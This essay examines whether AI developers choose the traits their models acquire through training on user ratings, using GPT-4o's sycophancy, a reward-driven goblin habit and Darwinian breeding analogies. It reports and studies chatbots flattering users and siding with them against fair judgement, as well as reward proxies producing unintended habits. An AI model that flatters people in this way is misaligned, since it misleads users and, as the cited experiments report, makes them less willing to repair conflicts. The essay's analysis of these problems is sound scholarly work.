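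Boudry's answer is a good defence of the claim that AI is domesticated, since people domesticated dogs without understanding genetics. But it does not show that breeders choose every trait they produce. The people who bred a poisonous potato controlled which plants reproduced, but they did not choose the poison. Boudry and Friederich do not need to claim that breeders choose every trait, because they set out to show that selfish AI is not the default outcome.

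Opacity also explains only part of what happened in OpenAI's two cases. Flattery and goblins are outward behaviour, and both were common enough to notice, though the source of the goblins was much harder to see.

### Choosing a trait and failing to stop it

Control over reproduction gives a developer the power to stop a trait. OpenAI used that power when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days. Müller and colleagues are concerned with the same power. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, summarising their recommendations, says that human control over the reproduction of AI must be centralised, "absolute and complete". However, a developer could meet that standard without knowing why its latest model flatters people.

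A developer that could have stopped a trait did not necessarily choose it, because a release decision covers a whole version, including traits that nobody has measured. Meta's experiment shows that the weight the developer gives to users' hearts matters, but users still contribute to the result by giving those hearts.

Defenders of the first view can respond that the developer chose to defer to users, just as someone who lets friends pick the restaurant has agreed to eat wherever they go. This is a good argument for holding the developer responsible, particularly since users never agreed to train anything. But agreeing to go along with a group's choice is different from making that choice, and people are often responsible for outcomes they did not choose.

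The argument from control is stronger once the developer knows about the trait. If OpenAI had kept the April version in service after concluding that it was sycophantic, it would have been making a decision about sycophancy. But control alone cannot settle how much a developer must know or expect before a release counts as choosing a trait.

The goblins are a useful test of this view because users' judgements do not complicate the case. From what OpenAI has said, it built the reward itself, set its strength and controlled every release. If picking the measure were enough to make a trait chosen, the goblins would clearly count as chosen, even though OpenAI did not know it was rewarding them.

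## Second view: users select traits that no developer picked

Users' judgements probably contributed to GPT-4o's flattery, even if they had no part in the goblins. On the second view, users can select a trait like this without trying to change the model. Each person rewards the answers they like or stays with the chatbot they enjoy, and together these choices produce a change that no developer wanted.

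### Competition among developers

A single company cannot decide what the whole market will offer. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, illustrates this with two invented stories. In the first, a well-meaning company called OpenMind develops human-level AI, sells it at a reasonable price and comes to dominate the industry, so its researchers' intentions shape nearly every AI system. In the second, which Hendrycks finds more realistic, many organisations adapt AI systems to their own purposes, and people's choices determine which designs spread and which disappear. A careful developer still decides what its own systems are like, but less careful rivals may supply most of the systems in use.

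Hendrycks measures a system's fitness by how widely it spreads. Products in greater demand spread further, and competitors imitate them, as other companies did with TikTok's short clips. Traits can pass between browser makers in the same way. After users abandoned Internet Explorer, Microsoft shifted its attention to Edge, which is built on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. According to Hendrycks, selection only requires successive products to resemble one another, not to be exact copies.

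Flattery could spread this way. Hendrycks observes that a system can win customers by merely appearing useful. He also warns that training on people's judgements rewards answers that fit their mistaken beliefs, which may turn a model into a "yes man". The market and training can each encourage flattery on their own. For example, a developer that kept all user ratings out of training could still lose customers to a more flattering rival, then imitate it to win them back.

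But market selection may be weaker than Hendrycks expects. Suppose two chatbots, one flattering and one plain, share all the users. Each month, 8% of the flattering chatbot's users switch to the plain one, and 10% of the plain chatbot's users switch to the flattering one. The flattering chatbot's share settles at about 56%, so the plain one survives. Flattery would take over only if something amplified this advantage, such as the smaller company copying the larger one.

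Flattery can spread simply because customers enjoy it, so the second view doesn't depend on Hendrycks's further conclusion that competition will produce selfish AI. Boudry and Friederich dispute that conclusion.

The economist Tyler Cowen also treats customers as the source of selection, but expects a milder result. In a March 2026 Marginal Revolution post, *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure*, he argues that customers who like one model will probably buy the next generation and so help pay for it, which means the model in effect reproduces by pleasing them. This encourages both usefulness and sycophancy, which Cowen thinks are already visible.

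Cowen contrasts this with choosing a mate. Some women may prefer unfaithful men and have unfaithful sons, who may then spread the women's genes. The preference can therefore persist even though such men are bad for the women. Cowen sees nothing comparable in the market for AI and considers its selection pressures relatively benign. His main reservation is that armed forces will favour obedient models, which may then carry out bad orders.

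The contrast is fair to the extent that buying a flattering chatbot does not produce children who like flattery. But people can favour something that harms them without passing on the preference, as smokers do. Cowen's argument therefore gives a stronger reason to expect users to select for flattery than to expect the result to be harmless.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In their paper on evolvable AI, published in *PNAS* in April 2026, Müller and colleagues consider settings where even the companies have limited control. Their breeder scenarios include genetic algorithms, a method from the 1960s in which a program repeatedly varies candidate solutions and keeps those that score best on a test people have written. One of their ecosystem examples is Tierra, an experiment in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites and arms races emerged without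 anyone deciding which programs should succeed.

Müller and colleagues think that parts of the AI industry already resemble an ecosystem. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so anyone can copy and modify those models cheaply. In a passage Boudry quotes, they write that "many selectors (users, hobbyists, competitors) shape fitness" in such settings, and that the process therefore looks more like ecology than husbandry. They add that selection continues after a model leaves its developer. A company may select for docility, and a platform that uses the model may then favour versions that hold people's attention or get past filters.

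The comparison with ecology can mean that nobody is in overall control or that nobody is choosing at all. Both are true of Tierra, but only the first is true of open-weight models, because people still decide which ones to download, modify and recommend. The second view requires only that nobody is in overall control.

ChatGPT is harder to classify. A breeder controls reproduction and sets the criteria for success. OpenAI had full control over GPT-4o's reproduction, but it shared control over the criteria with users, who decided which answers received a thumbs-up.

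Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but say regulators need measurable thresholds to apply it. They would assess both the model and the whole system around it. For traits like flattery, such an assessment would have to measure control over the selection criteria separately from control over copying. Otherwise it would class ChatGPT as ordinary breeding and leave out what users contribute.

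### Outcomes that nobody aimed at

Social scientists have long studied orderly results that nobody planned. Adam Smith argued that people pursuing their own interests in a market can serve the common good without meaning to, as if guided by an invisible hand. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit gave a general account of invisible-hand explanations in 1978, and Curren (1987) analyses it in *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered*. Such an explanation starts with a social pattern that looks designed, then shows how the actions of many people, each busy with their own affairs, could have produced it without any of them foreseeing or intending it.

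Curren discusses an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. Thirty-five white and thirty-five black residents live in random order along a street. Each wants only that their own group not be in the minority among nine houses, their own and the four on either side. Anyone dissatisfied moves to the nearest spot that meets this condition. After two rounds of moves, everyone is content and the street consists of six segregated clusters, though no resident asked for a segregated street.

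User ratings could produce flattery in a similar way, but only under three conditions. First, users must rate answers for their own reasons, not to campaign for a particular kind of model. The protests over GPT-4o's withdrawal in August 2025 fail this condition because the protesters openly asked for the model back. Second, users' tastes must be similar, or their ratings will largely cancel out. Third, the trait must depend on the ratings, so that a model trained on different ratings would have turned out differently.

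The comparison with Schelling's street is weaker when it comes to how ratings change the model. The residents' moves segregate the street directly, but ratings change a model only when a developer trains on them. A defender of the first view can therefore say that OpenAI made the change, rather than an invisible hand.

The operators of a stock exchange write the trading rules, run the computers and can suspend trading, but they do not choose the price of a share. That price comes from many buyers and sellers, most of whom are not trying to set it. So it is possible to build and run a system that combines people's choices and still leave the result to them. This defence fails if the operators know where the price will go and adjust the rules to send it there.

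Curren's discussion of foresight helps with such cases. Ullmann-Margalit required that participants neither foresee nor intend the result. Curren thinks this is too strict, because a trader may correctly predict the price of beets and still be unable to influence it. Curren's looser condition requires only that no person or group meets all three criteria of having the power to bring about the result, foreseeing it, and trying to achieve it.

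The April update to GPT-4o seems to meet this condition. Individual users had almost no power over the next version and were not trying to shape it. OpenAI had that power, but it was not trying to increase flattery. Meta's cheerful chatbot fits less well. Meta's researchers had power over the model and knew what kind of reply earned hearts, so they could partly foresee the result. It is debatable whether trying to earn more hearts counts as trying to make the model cheerful.

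The goblins meet Curren's condition because nobody foresaw them. But an invisible-hand explanation also requires many people whose separate choices add up to the result, and OpenAI's account describes only an accident inside one company.

Ullmann-Margalit also described a second kind of explanation, in which something like natural selection preserves social institutions that perform a useful role. For example, the Hopi people's rain ceremonies may have lasted because they brought scattered members of the group together. This evolutionary kind is supposed to show why a pattern persists, whereas the first kind, which adds up individual choices, is supposed to show how it arose. A model might have started to flatter because of the ratings used in training, and might still do so because people are loyal to versions that flatter. Curren doubts that the evolutionary kind is separate, and argues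 that any genuine examples would be a special class of the first kind.

In *The Invisible Hand and the Cunning of Reason*, Ullmann-Margalit (1997) returned to the distinction and argued that conservatives use the invisible hand against social planners because they fail to observe it. People could make a similar mistake about chatbots by assuming that if many users' choices made a model flattering, the flattery must serve those users well.

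### Evidence that users favour flattery

This view holds only if users tend to prefer flattery. Early research on sycophancy, including *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023), mostly measured whether models agree with explicit claims, such as that Nice is the capital of France. More recent experiments examine flattery about people's own conduct, where there is often no fact to check. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two such experiments, and the version published in *Science* under the same title in 2026 added a third.

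The researchers first measured how often eleven models from seven developers endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. One set of questions included 2,000 cases from a Reddit forum where members judge who is at fault in a dispute. The forum had blamed the person asking in all of these cases, but the models took that person's side 51% of the time. The test used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the model was already endorsing users' conduct before OpenAI's April 2025 update.

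Flattery was therefore common in models from competing developers, as we would expect from Hendrycks's argument. But the survey cannot show that users caused it, because the developers may have used similar training methods or trained their models on each other's outputs, and hired raters may have supplied many of the judgements used in training.

The experiments tested people's reactions directly. In two of them, with 804 and 801 participants, each person imagined being the poster in one of four disputes from the forum, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum that they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

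Participants rated the flattering replies roughly 9 to 15% higher in quality in all three experiments. In the first experiment and the live conversations, they also said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions, and their trust in it was 6 to 9% higher. The researchers tested a warm, human-like style separately in the first experiment and found no significant overall effect on these ratings, so people seemed to respond more to the model's verdict than to its tone.

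By pooling many ratings, a developer could receive a clear signal in favour of flattery even though each user's preference is modest and no individual user has much influence on the result. In the live conversations, flattery raised the quality rating by 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. The published confidence interval implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, a random participant from the flattered group would give a higher rating than one from the other group about 59% of the time. A single pair of ratings would therefore reveal very little. Among 10,000 independent pairs, the flattered participant would give the higher rating in about 5,900, and the chance of the other group giving the higher rating in most pairs would be practically zero.

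Participants may not have realised they were rewarding flattery. Cheng and colleagues found that they often called the flattering model objective, fair or honest, and described the critical model this way about as often. This fits an invisible-hand explanation well, since people who do not recognise flattery can hardly be aiming to increase it. The finding does not show whether they would still prefer flattering answers if someone pointed out the flattery.

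The same replies affected how people judged themselves. Flattered participants were 25 to 62% more convinced they were in the right, and 10 to 28% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship in other ways. When writing to the other person in the dispute, 50% of the flattered participants apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received critical replies. These results count against Cowen's description of the selection pressures as relatively benign, at least for people seeking advice about conflicts.

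The experiments compared endorsement only with outright disapproval, which is an important weakness in them as evidence that people prefer flattery. Cheng and colleagues included no neutral condition because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. In the live conversations, the critical model's instructions described the participant's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some participants may have disliked being condemned more than they enjoyed being praised. A balanced answer that mentioned the other person's perspective might have scored as well as the flattering one.

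The participants were also English speakers in the United States, and they reported only what they expected to do. The researchers did not train a new model on the ratings. They argue that optimising for immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic, and that developers have little incentive to stop it because flattery increases engagement. OpenAI withdrew the April update, which shows that public criticism can outweigh that incentive, at least when the flattery is blatant.

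### Many selectors, many breeders

Boudry accepts that many people influence which AI systems succeed, but denies that this makes the process blind. Thousands of medieval farmers and dog owners made separate decisions without a central breeding programme, often without intending to create a breed, and Boudry still regards the results as domesticated. He also regards harmful AI as domesticated when people select it for their own purposes. A chatbot that someone optimises to be addictive resembles a cigarette that a tobacco company has made as appealing as possible, because in both cases the harm comes from human aims.

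This is a good reply to the claim that many selectors amount to an ecology. Müller and colleagues did not return to the point in their July 2026 response, which focused on precaution, the limits of testing, deception and self-replication. But Boudry's reply does not establish which people select a trait, and the developer may not be among them. If thousands of dog owners created a breed, neither any single owner nor the person who sold them their first dogs chose it.

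Boudry also argues that a variety of selectors makes all AI less likely to converge on one type, just as breeders took dogs in many directions. That works when people maintain separate lines, but a chatbot company that trains one model on everyone's ratings combines their preferences. Suppose 60% of users like flattery and 40% dislike it equally strongly. Separate breeders would produce a flattering chatbot and a blunt one, but training a single model on the pooled ratings would push it towards flattery for everyone. Offering several personalities restores some of the variety, though OpenAI's experience with its Nerdy personality suggests that traits can spread from one to another.

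The comparison with breeders also overstates how much control ChatGPT's users have. A farmer who saves seed from the best plants decides what to sow next year, but a user who rates an answer only influences what OpenAI trains and releases, much as a shopper's purchases influence what a farmer grows. Hobbyists with open-weight models do resemble farmers, because they can keep and modify their own copies. However, a hobbyist who retrains a model is a small-scale developer, and may have chosen the new trait deliberately.

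The clearest cases for the second view therefore lie between these two. They involve people who influence what a later model learns but do no training themselves, such as Midjourney users whose preferred pictures end up in a public dataset. Each user selects a picture just to get a larger copy of it. If most of them prefer dramatic lighting, a model trained on their selections will produce more of it, even if neither its developer nor any of those users intended this.

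## Third view: people can breed a trait without aiming at it

Charles Darwin noticed that farmers, gardeners and dog owners often changed a breed just by keeping the animals and plants they liked. In *The Origin of Species* (1859), he called this unconscious selection. The third view holds that AI models acquire some of their traits in the same way. People can breed a trait for generations without aiming at it, so deliberate breeding and something like natural selection are not the only possible explanations for a trait.

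### Darwin's three kinds of selection

Darwin distinguished three kinds of selection in *Selection by Man*, a chapter of *The Variation of Animals and Plants under Domestication* (1868). In methodical selection, a breeder systematically tries to change a breed to match a predetermined standard. In unconscious selection, people preserve the animals they value most and destroy those they value less, with no thought of altering the breed. In natural selection, organisms survive or die in the struggle for existence without anyone choosing among them.

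A man who keeps pointers, for example, gets the best dogs he can and later breeds from his own best. He doesn't expect to change the breed, but Darwin had no doubt that this practice, continued for centuries, would modify any breed.

Darwin took a striking example from the writer William Youatt. Mr Buckley and Mr Burgess each kept a flock descended from the improved Leicester sheep of Robert Bakewell, an eighteenth-century breeder famous for his methodical approach. For more than fifty years they bred only from that stock, and according to Youatt nobody who knew the subject suspected either man of introducing other blood. Yet the two flocks grew so different that they looked like separate varieties. Darwin concluded that the owners had selected unconsciously, since they could not have expected or even wanted this result.

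The example is weaker evidence for selection than Darwin supposed, because he doesn't report what either man looked for in a ram, and two closed flocks can also drift apart by chance. But it does show that careful breeders can produce a difference they never planned. Buckley and Burgess were methodical in keeping their flocks pure, but not in producing the difference between them.

The same is true of AI developers. OpenAI says it meant the April 2025 update to make GPT-4o's default personality feel more intuitive and effective. It was therefore selecting methodically for a better personality. If users' ratings favoured flattery, it was also unconsciously selecting for flattery.

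### How firm the boundaries are

Darwin says in *Selection by Man* that unconscious selection shades into methodical selection, and that only extreme cases are clearly distinct. Someone who keeps an excellent animal usually hopes for offspring like it, but Darwin counts the selection as methodical only if the breeder also intends to improve the breed. Two breeders could therefore make identical matings and fall into different categories because their intentions differed.

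A breed can also begin unintentionally and later become a deliberate goal. Darwin thought the first person to favour a pigeon with a slightly larger tail never dreamed of the modern fantail. Later breeders knew what a fantail was and could breed towards it.

The boundary with natural selection is no clearer. Darwin imagined people who never thought about inheritance but saved their most useful animals during a famine. Those animals would leave more offspring, which he counted as unconscious selection. He also observed that domestic animals often have to find their own food for part of the year, which exposes them to natural selection. A herd might therefore change both because its owners protect the best milkers and because poor foragers starve.

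Historians can roughly date the move towards written standards for dogs. One researcher told The Sunday Post's *Ruff draft of history* that people had previously valued dogs mainly for what they did, and that dog shows drove the invention of modern breeds. Breeders recognised two types of terrier in the 1840s and ten by the end of the Victorian period. Howell, in *June 1859/December 1860*, explains that the Kennel Club was founded in 1873 to make the growing number of shows more consistent.

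In unconscious selection, people control which animals survive but do not foresee the trait that results. This makes it an awkward case for Boudry and Friederich, who consider selection less Darwinian the more foresight it involves. Boudry still counts it as domestication. Müller and colleagues had asked who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis to contain more of its active ingredient. Boudry considers such talk redundant, since human preferences already explain the result. That is a good answer for cannabis, because growers got what they wanted, but it is less helpful when breeding also produces something nobody wanted.

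### Who chose the Pug's breathing trouble?

Flat-faced dogs are an example. Bulldogs originally fought bulls for sport. *The Bulldog*, a chapter in an old dog manual, explains that a set-back nose let the dog breathe while it held on. The chapter calls for large nostrils but notes that few recent prize-winners had them. Parliament abolished bull-baiting in 1835. Country Life's *How a bullbaiting dog became a beloved British icon* quotes the dog historian Edward Ash, who wrote in 1927 that people then bred the dog for "fancy" and exaggerated the features it had once needed for fighting.

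Many Pugs, French Bulldogs and English Bulldogs have brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome, in which soft tissue blocks the airway. Breeders have shortened these dogs' skulls, but the tongue and soft palate have not shrunk to match. Packer, Hendricks and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of Facial Conformation on Canine Health*, examined 700 dogs of many breeds at a veterinary hospital, then 154 flat-faced dogs elsewhere. The risk rose steeply as the muzzle got shorter relative to the cranium. The syndrome occurred only in dogs whose muzzles were less than half as long as their craniums.

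Several groups contributed to these flat faces. Kennel clubs publish the breed standards, and Packer and colleagues list eight breeds whose standards describe a short muzzle, face or nose. Judges award prizes to dogs that fit the standard, and breeders decide which dogs to mate. Buyers provide the demand, and *Perception of dog health and attitudes towards BOAS grading among Danish owners* cites a British finding that appearance influenced buyers of flat-faced breeds more than any other factor. According to *Consequences and Management of Canine Brachycephaly in Veterinary Practice*, British registrations of French Bulldogs rose by 3,104% in the decade or so after 2007, even though a BBC documentary drew attention to the health of pedigree dogs in 2008.

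But buyers may not want faces as flat as the ones breeders supply. In *Beauty versus the beast*, Youens, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) showed 4,899 people in the UK artificial images of three breeds, each in its typical form, a less extreme form with a longer muzzle, and a more extreme form. On a scale from 1 to 10 for attractiveness, the less extreme Pug averaged 5.3, the typical one 3.2 and the most extreme 2.0. People who had owned purebred flat-faced dogs also preferred the less extreme versions.

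This survey may overstate the public's preference for longer muzzles. Nine in ten respondents were women, a fifth worked with animals, and animal charities and veterinary practices helped to recruit them. Respondents also rated pictures, which is different from buying a puppy. Still, the survey shows how buyers could increase the number of flat-faced dogs without favouring the flattest faces. Some purebred populations now have so little variation that a buyer who wants a Pug may struggle to find one with a longer muzzle.

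Show judges are more attached to breed standards than buyers are. *Awareness, experiences, and opinions by owners, breeders, show judges, and veterinarians* (Åsbjer, Hedhammar and Engdahl, 2024) asked people in Sweden whether it was important to follow the breed standard even if it could be associated with health problems. Among the 118 judges, 59% agreed fully or partly, compared with 38% of breeders, 27% of owners and 7% of veterinarians. Only about a fifth of those invited completed the survey, so these percentages are rough. The groups also overlapped, because 114 of the judges were breeders.

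Breeders produced the short face by methodical selection, since they were working towards a written description of it. But no standard calls for a blocked airway. As long as the people involved did not connect the breathing trouble with the short face, it resulted from unconscious selection. Packer and colleagues note that owners often mistake signs of the trouble for normal behaviour in the breed. Ignorance is a weaker explanation today, since every judge in the Swedish survey had heard about the health problems. Someone who knows the risk and still breeds for a very flat face at least accepts the breathing trouble, even without wanting it.

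### Selection of a trait and selection for a trait

In 1984 the philosopher Elliott Sober drew a distinction that helps with traits like this. He illustrated it with his young son's toy, in a passage that *Is Hodges' model a selection machine?* (2017) quotes. The toy is a closed cylinder containing balls of different sizes and a stack of discs. The holes in each disc are smaller than those in the disc above. When the child shakes the cylinder, the balls fall until they reach a disc whose holes are too small for them, so only the smallest balls reach the bottom.

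Suppose that all the smallest balls are green. Shaking the toy then collects the green balls at the bottom. In Sober's terms, there is selection of green balls but selection for small size, because a ball's size determines whether it fits through the holes. If the child repainted the balls, the same ones would still fall to the bottom.

*From Toys to Games* explains why biologists need the distinction. Traits can be linked, for instance when one gene affects several of them, and linked traits evolve together even if only one helps the organism survive and reproduce. Saying that there was selection for a trait is therefore a claim about causes, which the trait's spread alone can't establish.

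Breeders did not select for the Pug's breathing trouble, which doesn't help a dog win prizes. But the trouble is more closely tied to the flat face than a ball's colour is to its size. Packer and colleagues distinguish unwanted traits that come from inbreeding, or from genes that tend to be inherited together, from those that are direct physical consequences of the desired trait. Breeders may be able to break a genetic link while keeping the trait they want, but if the flat face itself obstructs the airway, they will probably have to accept a longer face to fix the breathing.

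Crossbreeding tests how much of the Pug's appeal would remain after that change. *A solution right under our nose?* (Youens, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) compared 51 Pugs with 99 crosses between Pugs and either Beagles or Jack Russell Terriers. The muzzle was on average 15% as long as the cranium in the Pugs, and 36% to 38% as long in the crosses. After a short exercise test, 98 of the 99 crosses breathed normally, but none of the Pugs did. Owners in all three groups reported feeling about equally close to their dogs, and the dogs' behaviour was mostly similar. The owners had chosen their own dogs, so this does not prove that a typical Pug buyer would be as happy with a cross. Most of the crosses were also first-generation, and later generations may vary more.

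The distinction also matters for flattery. Users may give a thumbs-up because an answer makes them feel understood. Answers that show a good grasp of a user's problem may also tend to take the user's side. Training on the ratings would then make a model more flattering, even if users were rewarding only the understanding. In that case, users would give just as many thumbs-up to an answer that disagreed with them but made them feel equally understood.

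But agreement may be part of what makes people feel understood. If so, agreement helps cause the good ratings, and users are selecting for flattery even if they would never describe their preference that way. This is a serious possibility because, in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the model's verdict mattered more than its warmth.

A trait can also begin as a side effect and become a target later in the process. Some Meta users left hearts at the end of a conversation, on replies that happened to contain goodbyes. Meta then trained a model to predict hearts from the text of the replies. If that model learned to give higher scores to replies containing "bye", the training rewarded the word itself and so selected for goodbyes, although the users had not.

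Similarly, the responses that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, so OpenAI's comparison of scores doesn't prove that the creatures themselves earned the reward. A better test would be to replace "goblin" with a duller noun in the same response and score it again. The surplus of other creatures, such as raccoons and pigeons, suggests that the reward favoured a style of metaphor more than one particular word. If so, filtering creature words out of the training data would not have been enough on its own, because the reward, if kept, could have encouraged some other whimsical habit.

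### Four roles

A Victorian pigeon fancier could decide what counted as a good bird, judge the birds and choose which ones to mate, but still depended on chance for new variations. As Darwin pointed out, nobody would try to make a fantail before seeing a pigeon with a slightly unusual tail. With dogs and chatbots, more people share the work, so "the selector" can mean whoever produces the variants, sets the criterion, judges the variants or controls the copying.

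| Role | Flat-faced dogs | Flattery in GPT-4o | Goblins in the GPT-5 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produces the variants | Breeders, from a limited range of dogs | OpenAI, by generating many responses and training candidate versions | OpenAI, in the same way |
| Sets the criterion | Kennel clubs, and buyers of pets | OpenAI, by choosing the reward signals and their weights | OpenAI, by building the Nerdy reward |
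| Supplies the judgements | Show judges and buyers | Users, alongside OpenAI's testers and other reward signals | The Nerdy reward; OpenAI has not said whether human ratings lay behind it |
| Controls the copying | Breeders | OpenAI | OpenAI |

The first view emphasises the criterion and the copying, and the second emphasises the judgements. For GPT-4o, OpenAI controlled the criterion and the copying, while users supplied some of the judgements. OpenAI acknowledged this division when it wrote that user feedback was critical to its decisions but that it was responsible for interpreting that feedback correctly.

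In the goblin case, OpenAI appears to have filled all the roles itself, apart from any human raters behind the Nerdy reward. Unconscious selection by the company therefore explains the goblins more easily than selection by users does. OpenAI wanted a playful personality and kept rewarding responses that seemed playful, without knowing that it was also breeding a habit of mentioning goblins.

### Whether this only relabels the dispute

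Critics of the third view could say that it only renames the problem. People disagree about whether the company or its users produced GPT-4o's flattery, and calling the process unconscious selection does not settle that. This is a fair criticism of the term, because the term fits the flattery and the goblins equally well even though they had different causes.

The four roles are more useful because they help predict which interventions would work. UK welfare campaigns have tried to persuade people not to buy flat-faced dogs, but Youens and colleagues say the campaigns appear to have had limited effect. If their survey is right, much of the public already prefers longer muzzles, so telling buyers that moderate faces look better would change little while breeders offer so few dogs with them.

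In 2026 the Royal Kennel Club began recommending that breeders not use dogs with either of the two worst grades for breathing. That would rule out 24 of the 51 Pugs that Youens and colleagues examined, but none of the other 27 had normal breathing, so breeders following the advice would still be choosing among affected dogs. Crossing Pugs with other breeds changes the variants breeders can choose from, and it produced normal breathing in nearly every cross. For Pugs, the shortage of healthy variants seems to be a greater obstacle than the public's taste.

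The same reasoning gives different advice for the two chatbot cases. If OpenAI's account of the goblins is correct, collecting ratings from a different group of users would not have stopped them, whereas removing the Nerdy reward should have helped. Developers can intervene against flattery at more points. After withdrawing the April update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, which change the criterion for release. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try models early and give direct feedback, which adds a new source of judgements. Finally, it committed to blocking launches over a model's behaviour even when A/B tests looked good, which is a decision about copying.

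Early feedback from volunteers will help only if they notice or dislike flattery more than the trial users who approved of the April model did. Blocking a launch can keep a flattering version away from the public even if users prefer it. But if training still uses the same ratings with the same weight, the next candidate may flatter people too.

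## What it takes for a developer to have chosen a trait

Suppose that after withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o, OpenAI had trained another update on the same ratings, and that update had flattered people too. The company could hardly have claimed a second time that it had not chosen the flattery. Its control over training and release and its users' tastes would have been the same as in April, and the only difference would have been that it now knew training on those ratings could lead to flattery.

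The three views disagree partly because "chosen" can mean several things. A developer may have chosen a trait in any of four senses:

1. It stated the trait as an aim, in public or in its own records.
2. It foresaw the trait as a likely result of optimising the proxy, and went ahead.
3. It found the trait in a version and kept it, by releasing that version or leaving it in service.
4. It could have found and prevented the trait with reasonable checks, but did not.

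Foreseeing a trait requires the developer to have some idea of how the proxy will change the model, while keeping one only requires it to know that the model has the trait. A trait can be preventable even if the developer knew neither, so this fourth sense is closer to negligence than to what people usually mean by choice.

If only stated aims count, developers choose very little of what their models learn, because a language model picks up more habits of grammar, tone and layout than any document could list. This standard would also give developers a reason not to state their aims. A company that noticed flattery was bringing people back could leave it alone and, by writing nothing down, not count as having chosen it.

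A useful standard for whether a developer chose a trait has to depend on what the developer knew or could reasonably have found out. If control were enough, developers would choose every trait of every version they release, including faults so rare that no practical test would find them, and "chosen" would mean no more than "released". A company that spent months looking for a fault and missed it would have chosen the fault just as much as one that never looked.

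### Intended and foreseen effects

Philosophers distinguish what people intend from what they merely foresee. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of doing good, even if causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits the idea to Thomas Aquinas and gives a modern example. A terror bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, while a tactical bomber attacks a military target knowing that civilians will die. Both expect the same number of deaths. But if the civilians had all left beforehand, only the terror bomber's plan would have failed.

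The same test works for chatbots. If the April update had earned just as many thumbs-up without becoming more flattering, OpenAI would presumably have been pleased, so it probably did not intend the flattery. A company that increases flattery because it brings people back is more like the terror bomber. Its plan fails without the flattery, so it intends the flattery whether or not it admits this.

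Not intending a harm is only a limited defence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, calling civilian deaths a side effect does not by itself clear the bomber of responsibility. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that people who foresee such harm must accept extra risk, or give up some benefit, to reduce it. Similarly, a developer that expects users' ratings to encourage flattery might have to give those ratings less weight and accept a less popular model.

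A developer that releases a version accepts all its traits together, which raises a further difficulty. If people decide on whole options, side effects included, and intend whatever they decide on, then they seem to intend the side effects too. Rozeboom, in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, examines attempts to avoid this conclusion. Gilbert Harman and Stewart Goetz deny that a decision covers the whole option. Michael Bratman and Rozeboom instead deny that people intend everything they decide on. This second view fits model releases well, because under it a developer can choose a version with a known fault without intending the fault.

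Whether a developer chose a trait also depends on what it could have done instead. *Contrastive Intentions* proposes that people intend to do one thing rather than another, so a description of an intention is incomplete without the alternative. In April 2025, OpenAI decided to launch an update rather than withhold it, but it was not choosing between a flattering model and an otherwise identical one that didn't flatter. If a developer can remove a trait without changing much else, leaving it in place comes much closer to choosing it.

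It can still be hard to tell a means from a side effect, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of closeness. Suppose a developer wants people to leave conversations feeling good about themselves, and the model flatters them. The flattery could be a side effect of pursuing that aim or the means of achieving it. The goblins raise a milder version of the problem. OpenAI asked for playful language in the Nerdy personality, and a goblin metaphor is playful language, but that request did not include using the same creature again and again.

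Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Readers may therefore be quicker to say that OpenAI chose the flattery than that it chose the goblins, even if the company knew equally little about both in advance.

### Applying the four senses to the two cases

Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that it aimed to make GPT-4o more flattering. It is less certain whether the company foresaw the flattery. Its staff had discussed the general risk, and Hendrycks had warned of it publicly in 2023, but knowing about a risk is different from expecting it to occur in a particular update. OpenAI says it did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. This suggests that it did not foresee such a large increase in flattery, although it had an obvious interest in presenting the result as a surprise.

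OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so it did not keep the increase in sycophancy for long. The testers' earlier sense that the model was slightly off is not the same as finding flattery. But restoring the previous version reversed only the increase. Cheng and colleagues found that a November 2024 version of GPT-4o endorsed users' conduct too readily, and OpenAI's staff were already discussing sycophancy in the model. The company may therefore have kept a milder form of the trait.

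There is a good case that reasonable checks would have prevented the April increase. OpenAI knew about the risk, but the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. A basic test for flattery need not take much work. Suppose the old version takes the user's side in 50% of a set of personal disputes and the new one does so in 60%. With 400 disputes per version, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 200 comparisons. Writing good test questions takes more work than this calculation suggests, but a company of OpenAI's size could have done it.

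A trait can become more chosen over time, as the goblins did. OpenAI was aiming for playfulness, not goblins, and says it rewarded the goblins unknowingly. But after launching GPT-5.1, it measured the increase in goblins and left the trait alone. So it chose to keep them in a weak sense, without knowing what caused them or how common they would become.

GPT-5.5 is a stronger example because employees noticed the goblins in testing and OpenAI released the model anyway. OpenAI tried to remove the trait in Codex with an instruction to suppress it, but the habit persisted in ChatGPT. OpenAI may reasonably have decided that a harmless habit did not justify delaying a better model, but that would still have been a decision to accept a known trait.

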